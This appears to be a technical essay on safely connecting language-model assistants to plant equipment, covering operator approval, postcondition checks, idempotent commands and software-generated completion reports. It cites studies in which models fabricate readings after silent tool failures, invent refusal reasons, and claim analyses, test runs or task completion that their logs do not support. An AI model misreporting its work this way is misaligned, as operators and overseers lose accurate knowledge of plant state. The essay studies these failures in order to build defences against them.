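In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decisions. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information.

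An assistant could still pass on a request to close V-101, provided that a person approves it and something other than the language model decides whether it is safe. A rule-checking program and the controller's interlocks could make the safety decision. CISA and its partners urge caution where AI acts on a process directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and training in checking an AI's output against other sensors.

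They also recommend favoring designs in which the plant's network sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access back in. An assistant that only answers questions about V-101 can work that way, but one that closes the valve needs a route for its commands, which an attacker might also use.

The principles are voluntary. Following them means providing enough transparency to involve operators in decisions, but they do not specify what an operator must see before approving a command. A plant could therefore meet the wording by having an operator answer "Proceed?" fifty times a shift, which would give little protection.

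Nuclear regulation places more weight on how people perform. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes a US rule for advanced reactors that the NRC completed this year. It requires plant designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people support safety or emergency functions. The rule binds designs licensed under it, whereas NRC staff use the guidelines on confirmation steps and on-screen controls to judge a design. The NRC is also studying what further guidance its reviewers will need for more autonomous plants.

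Morrow and Hughes Green explain that applicants use realistic trials to show that operators can do their work in normal and abnormal conditions. If an applicant proposed an assistant that could operate valves, the trial could mix a few confirmation requests that name the wrong valve with many correct ones. The share of these wrong requests that operators rejected would measure how much protection the approval step provides.

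## Checks after the command is sent, and how the result is reported

Even if an operator correctly approves a command to close valve V-101, the valve may stay open because its motor has failed. Software can detect this only by reading the plant's sensors after sending the command. It compares the readings with a postcondition, a testable statement of what must be true of the plant if the action worked. The operator then needs a report that includes only what those readings support.

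### Testing whether V-101 closed

A postcondition check has five steps.

1. State the expected result before sending the command. For V-101, the position switch should show the valve fully shut and the flow in the feed line should be near zero. An engineer has to write this down for each kind of command, because software cannot work it out from the command alone, as Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out.
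2. Record the starting values. If the flow was already zero, a zero afterwards proves nothing.
3. Wait as long as healthy equipment needs. The limits used earlier for V-101 were 12 seconds for the switch and 60 seconds for the flow.
4. Read signals that come from the valve and the process. Reading back the stored command shows only that the controller kept it.
5. Return true, false or unknown.

For V-101, the three answers could have these definitions:

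- True: the switch changed from "not shut" to "shut" within 12 seconds, and the flow is below 0.5 cubic metres an hour at 60 seconds.
- False: at 60 seconds the switch still shows "not shut" and the flow is 0.5 or more.
- Unknown: any other result, including signals that disagree, a reading that is missing or more than five seconds old, or starting values that make the test meaningless.

The 0.5 allows for a meter that reads slightly above zero when the pipe is shut. The table gives a message for each outcome, and the times in the messages are invented.

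| Outcome | Message to the operator |
|---|---|
| True | V-101 is shut. Switch: shut at 14:02:10. Flow: 20 before the command, 0.1 at 14:03:00. |
| False | V-101 is not shut. Switch: not shut at 14:03:00. Flow: still 20. The tank is still filling. |
| Unknown, signals disagree | Cannot confirm that V-101 is shut. Switch: shut. Flow: still 20. Treat the valve as open and check the tank level. |
| Unknown, reading missing | Cannot confirm that V-101 is shut. Switch: shut at 14:02:10. No flow reading since 14:01:40. Treat the valve as open. |

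The check needs an "unknown" result because otherwise it would have to report "true" or "false" even when the flow meter is dead. A wrong "true" could lead someone to open a drain on a live line, and a wrong "false" could send a technician to a valve that works. Anyone whose next step depends on V-101 being shut should assume it is open when the result is "unknown".

The assistant also shouldn't wait the full 60 seconds to report a problem. If the switch has not closed at 12 seconds, the assistant can report that immediately and add the flow reading when it is available.

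### What to report while the process is still responding

During that first minute, it is too early for the assistant to report "done", but if it says nothing, the operator may send the command again. It can instead give an interim message: "The controller accepted the close command at 14:02:00. Effect not yet seen. Result expected by 14:03:00." The expected time is useful because some participants in the formaldehyde simulator abandoned correct steps when they could not tell how long to wait. Software must replace the interim message with a result by that time.

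A minute is short compared with many processes. On the Korean air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep*, the chamber took about an hour to reach its target temperature, although the controller stored each new setpoint almost immediately. A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a check of the chamber should expect:

temperature rise after time t = g × Δs × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here Δs is the change in the supply air setpoint, g is the eventual rise in chamber temperature for each degree of that change (0.15 to 0.2 °C), and τ is the time constant of about three hours. With g at 0.175 and the setpoint raised by 2 °C, the chamber should be 0.02 °C warmer after ten minutes, 0.10 °C after an hour and 0.22 °C after three hours. A check for the full 0.35 °C rise at ten minutes would report a working command as a failure. The assistant could accurately report: "Setpoint raised from 17 to 19 °C and read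 back at 10:00; chamber expected to be about 0.2 °C warmer by 13:00."

For a slow process, the check needs the trend before the command as well as the starting value. The plant's software limited the total setpoint change in a run to 3 °C, which, by the same formula, should warm the chamber by only about 0.15 °C in an hour. Yet in four runs the chamber reached the target band, which started 0.3 °C above the initial average, in about an hour. Either the chamber responds faster at first than the formula assumes or it was already warming. The two runs that missed the band began with the chamber warmer than its equilibrium, after other people's daytime experiments, so it was probably cooling by itself.

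### When the reply to a command is missing

Sometimes the controller's reply never arrives. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the response channel, which carries the reply to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. They list four ways the two can fail to match. The right-hand column shows how each applies to V-101.

| Failure | What happens | Possible equivalent for V-101 |
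|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The action may have worked, but the reply is lost | V-101 closes, but the acknowledgement never arrives |
| Delayed visibility | The action worked, but a reading still shows the old state | The flow value dates from before the valve closed |
| Partial success | Only some of the intended changes happen | The valve goes into manual mode but gets no close command |
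| Stale conflict | Someone else has changed the system since the agent last read it | A colleague has taken local control of the valve |

After a timeout, even an excellent model may be unable to choose the right next step. Wang (2026) explains in *Callability Is Not Operability* that the agent can see the same timeout whether or not the action happened. If repeating the action is harmful when it has already happened and necessary when it hasn't, no rule that depends only on the timeout can be right in both cases. The agent needs either evidence of which case it is in or a command that is safe to repeat in both.

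Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues provide both in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. It works as follows:

1. Send the command with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it.
2. If the reply is a definite success or failure, accept it and stop.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait and then test the postcondition.
4. If the test returns true, report success without sending the command again. If it returns false, send the command again with the same key. If it returns unknown, wait and go through the loop again.
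5. When the permitted attempts run out, report failure.

A plant would need to change three parts of the published loop. Step 2 accepts a success reply without testing the postcondition, so if valve V-101 had seized but the command was acknowledged, the loop would end with a false success. Step 5 turns "unknown" into "failure", although the valve may have closed. The loop can also end immediately after resending a command and report failure without checking whether the second attempt worked. A plant version should test the postcondition after every command, including the last, and keep "unknown" as a possible final result.

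The experiment used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated business system. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected the four kinds of failure at three levels. Each kind had a probability of 2 to 5 percent at the low level and 10 to 35 percent at the high level. There were 25 runs for each combination of task, level and method, or 300 in all.

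| Task | Failure level | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper | Duplicate actions, retry only | Duplicate actions, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

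Duplicate actions occurred in 74 of 150 runs without the wrapper and 18 of 150 with it, while task success rose from 133 runs to 149. At the high failure level, the retry-only agent completed 96 percent of the invoice tasks but repeated an action in 76 percent of them. Checking only the final state would have missed those repeats. On a plant, a repeated action could mean dosing a tank twice.

The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but two of the p-values in its table, 0.0502 and 0.0622, are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Success improved significantly only for the customer task at the high level. The comparison also favored the wrapper, because the retry-only agent was prompted to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

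A separate experiment on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking. Retrying without a check gave about 58 percent success, with duplicates in 42 percent of runs. Checking and never retrying gave 80 percent success and 20 percent duplicates, while checking before a retry gave 72 percent success and 28 percent duplicates. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to resend plant commands automatically. For V-101, an assistant could check, report what it found and let the operator decide whether to try again.

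Similarly, Wang found that adding a postcondition check with three newer models reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid the errors in the test. Wang injected false reports of success and failure, so the figures measure how much a check helps when a report is wrong, not how often reports are wrong in ordinary use.

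### Which commands are safe to repeat

A command is idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Close V-101" is idempotent, since a shut valve stays shut. "Raise the feed flow setpoint by 5 percent" is not idempotent, since if the setpoint starts at 20 cubic metres an hour, the first command raises it to 21 and an accidental repeat raises it to 22.05.

| Command | Effect of an accidental repeat |
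|---|---|
| Close V-101 | None, if the valve is still shut |
| Set the feed flow to 21 | None, if nobody has changed the setpoint since |
| Raise the feed flow by 5 percent | A second increase |
| Switch the pump to its other state | The first command is undone |
| Add 100 litres of additive | A double dose |

Software can make the 5 percent request safe by reading the current setpoint, calculating the new one and sending "set the feed flow to 21". The confirmation request can show the same figure, so the operator has a chance to catch a wrong starting value. The additive command can't be made safe this way, because nobody can take the additive out of the tank. If the reply to that kind of command is ambiguous, the dosing meter should always be checked before the command is repeated.

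Even a repeated "close" command can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose V-101 shuts but the reply is lost, and a colleague then opens the valve for another job. A delayed second command would shut it again. The Swedish grid's rule that stations ignore commands more than 30 seconds old partly protects against this. A conditional command also helps, because it takes effect only if the equipment is still in the state the sender last saw. In Wang's tests, such conditions and related protections cut unsafe actions by 50 percentage points when the system's state or the agent's permissions had changed.

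Idempotency keys work only if the receiving system stores them. An engineer could program V-101's controller to store the key of the last request and ignore a second message with the same key. Each new request needs its own key, even if its wording matches an earlier one. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. Two deliberate requests to raise the flow by 5 percent in the same block would therefore get the same key, and the system would discard the second.

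### Readings that arrive marked "ok"

A postcondition check needs usable readings. If a language model interprets the readings, it can turn an unusable one into a false report. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models tell the user when a tool call runs properly but returns nothing usable.

The benchmark has 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional internal system, including banking, stock control, device telemetry and sensors. Each question asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply, such as the processor load on a particular server. The software forced the model to call the tool, and every call for a given question, including repeats, returned the same unusable result. Of the eight kinds of failure, two came with the status "error" and six with "ok".

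The researchers sorted the answers into four groups:

- An honest report withholds the value and correctly says that the tool failed.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a policy that does not exist.
- A hedged answer gives a value with a warning.
- A fabrication gives a value without a warning.

They then calculated the dishonest rate:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all answers

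"Dishonest" here describes the answer, not a motive. The main results cover 688 of the 1,024 questions. The other 336 were for something the tool was never meant to provide, so a refusal on those grounds could be true.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a short prompt like those that companies use, gave dishonest answers to 97 of the 688 questions (14.10 percent). All but one were fabrications. Whether the model answered dishonestly depended almost entirely on whether the tool had signalled the failure.

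| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by a "redacted" marker | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

Some of these fabricated answers would be more harmful than others. Some repeat the tool's unusable text as if it were the answer, and an operator who read "the flow is [REDACTED]" would know that something had gone wrong. Others treat missing data as zero, which would be dangerous for V-101 because a missing flow reading would look like evidence that the valve had closed. The published rates combine both kinds with wholly invented values.

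Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt that required the model to write a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. It listed the conditions that count as failure, including errors, empty or redacted results, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10 to 0.87 percent (from 97 answers to six). Ninety-two answers improved and one got worse.

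Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a failure status to declare worked less well. The rate was 4.51 percent when this instruction replaced the original one to rely on the tool's value, and 6.54 percent when the researchers used both. They conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they examined specified what to do when a tool fails. On the half of the subject areas kept back for testing, adding the status line to three of those prompts reduced the dishonest rate from 13.41 to 3.56 percent for LlamaIndex, from 12.06 to 5.81 percent for smolagents, and from 28.29 to 6.09 percent for CrewAI.

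Ordinary software can also act on the line. The model's answer was honest more than 99.6 percent of the time when it declared a failure, but it fabricated in 45.8 to 49.1 percent of cases when it left the line out. A runner should therefore treat a missing line as a failure and withhold the answer.

This evidence has several limits when applied to a plant. The questions were about readings, and no model had to operate anything or report that an action was complete. "OK" on the status line would mean only that a usable reading had arrived, and that reading could still show V-101 open. Every result the models received in the benchmark was unusable, so the test does not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and newer ones may do better. A larger model from the same family graded the answers, and one person checked a sample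 of 30.

The sharp difference between "error" and "ok" nevertheless suggests a remedy that does not require changing the model. As future work, Sethi and colleagues propose converting unmarked failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. For V-101, the runner could reject a flow value that is missing, out of range or too old, and return "error: no valid flow reading since 14:01:40".

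In an example from *ToolGate* (2026), a weather service returned "success" with a temperature and a description of the sky, but the postcondition also required the humidity. The software marked the call as failed, left its record of the world unchanged and tried another service. This kind of check tests the form of the data, not its truth, so a well-formed zero from a frozen flow meter would pass.

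### Letting software write the completion report

A model can give a false report even when a usable reading is available, as the invented read-backs on the air-handling plant showed. One solution is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, write the completion report from logged commands and readings. Several recent works propose parts of such a system.

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe software in use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the United States. The gateway between the model and its tools can drop a tool call without reporting it. When this happened, models described analyses that had never run, including tables and file sizes. The software now blocks any reply that contains the text of a tool call if no tool has run in that turn, and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it shows the user a notice that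 nothing ran. As described, this guard depends on the text of an attempted call, so it might miss a reply that only says "V-101 is closed".

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that checks an assistant's claims against records of its tool calls. The program that runs the tools creates a receipt for each call, with the time, the tool's name and key facts from the output, and signs it with a secret key that the model cannot see. The model must label each claim in its reply with the receipt that supports it, and software compares the claim with the receipt. In tests on prepared replies with planted errors, the system caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6 percent of misstated counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds to each reply. Models followed the labelling instruction only 85 to 92 percent of the time, and the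 system treats an unlabelled reply as unsupported.

A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. An assistant might support "V-101 is shut" with a real reading from V-107, or with yesterday's reading from V-101. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this by tying each claim to the exact passage of its source, the version of that source and the sequence of actions that produced the claim. They treat whether the source supports the claim as a separate question, since an intact record can accompany a bad inference.

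In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with logs from thousands of real programming sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which is unsurprising because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, some reports claimed outcomes that the log did not support. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. The researchers suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marking any claim that has no such action. For "V-101 is shut", that action would be reading the switch and the flow after the command, not sending the command itself.

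They also tried using a language model to match claims to logs. On 99 claims that simple rules could not settle, the model marked 66 as supported, while a person marked 36. This result and the poor results of Advani's judges are good reasons to use a fixed rule instead of a model for matching wherever a rule is enough.

Claims of completion deserve the most scrutiny. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked the final reports of agents that build or improve other agents against the records of their work. Nine reports were inconsistent with the records, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was inconsistent, but with so few reports, the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as about 13 percent.

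None of these works tests a completion report written entirely by software for a plant operator. The design below is inferred from them and from *Narrow and Deep*, where Joo and Kim concluded that the log should be the record of what was done. The runner fills in every entry, and the heading "V-101: confirmed shut" appears only if the postcondition test returns true.

| Item | Value | Source | Time |
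|---|---|---|---|
| Close command | Accepted | Controller | 14:02:00 |
| Position | Not shut, then shut | Limit switch on V-101 | 14:02:10 |
| Flow | 20 before the command, now 0.1 | Feed line flow meter | 14:03:00 |

The model cannot invent these entries because it does not write them. The source column shows whether two entries depend on the same sensor, and the times show whether a reading came before the command. An operator who returns an hour later can also see from the times that the report gives the valve's position at 14:03, not its current position.

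The model could still explain the result below the table, for example by suggesting why the switch and the flow disagree. But if it can write "V-101 is closed" under a heading that reads "not confirmed", some operators will believe it. It would be safer to hide the model's text until the test has finished, then show it in a different style, labeled as commentary.

A report built this way will still contain false entries if a switch is stuck or the address list has an error. The table's official appearance may make the operator less likely to question them, as the green ticks may have done in the browser-agent study. However, an engineer can trace a false entry to the sensor or address that needs repair, which is not possible with a sentence that a model invented.

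### How much an independent check is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the check having different weaknesses from the command. Suppose that one close command in 500 fails and that the check wrongly passes 1 percent of those failures. If the errors are independent, the share of all commands that fail unnoticed is

1/500 × 0.01 = 1/50,000

At 50 commands a shift, that is one every 1,000 shifts.

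Now suppose that in 10 percent of failures, whatever stopped the command from working also defeats the check. The other 90 percent still face a check that misses 1 percent. The share that fail unnoticed becomes

1/500 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 1/500 × 0.109 ≈ 1/4,600

or one about every 92 shifts. The check looks the same to the operator, but it lets through almost 11 times as many failures.

Improving the check would barely help, because even if it caught every failure without a shared cause, one command in 5,000 would still fail unnoticed. Cutting the shared faults from 10 percent of failures to 1 percent would reduce that to about one in 25,000 without any improvement to the check.

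A command and its check can share a fault. An error in the address list can send both the command and the position reading to V-107, and Kim and colleagues found a program and its checks misreading the same sensor signal. The flow meter protects against the address error only if its address comes from another source, such as a separate list that another engineer has checked against the pipework. A person beside the valve is an even more independent check, which fits the 3 percent share of false success in Advani's telecom tests.

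A check can also reject commands that worked. If it does so 1 percent of the time, 500 close commands will produce about five false alarms and one real one, so only about one alarm in six will be genuine.
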